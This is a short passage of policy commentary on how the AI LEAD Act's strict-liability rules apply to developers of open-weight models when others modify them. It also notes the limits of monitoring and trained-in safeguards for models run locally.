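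The AI LEAD Act gives developers of open-weight models only limited protection when other people modify their models. It excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer neither authorised the change nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Anyone who releases an open-weight model expects other people to modify it. A developer that warned against removing safeguards could argue that it had not authorised that particular change, but it would struggle to show that it could not reasonably have anticipated it.

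When someone runs a downloaded model on their own laptop, there is no provider to follow the rule. Requiring the developer to monitor such use would defeat much of the purpose of open weights, and a determined user could disable the monitoring anyway. A minimum standard would protect that user only if the safeguards trained into the model still worked.
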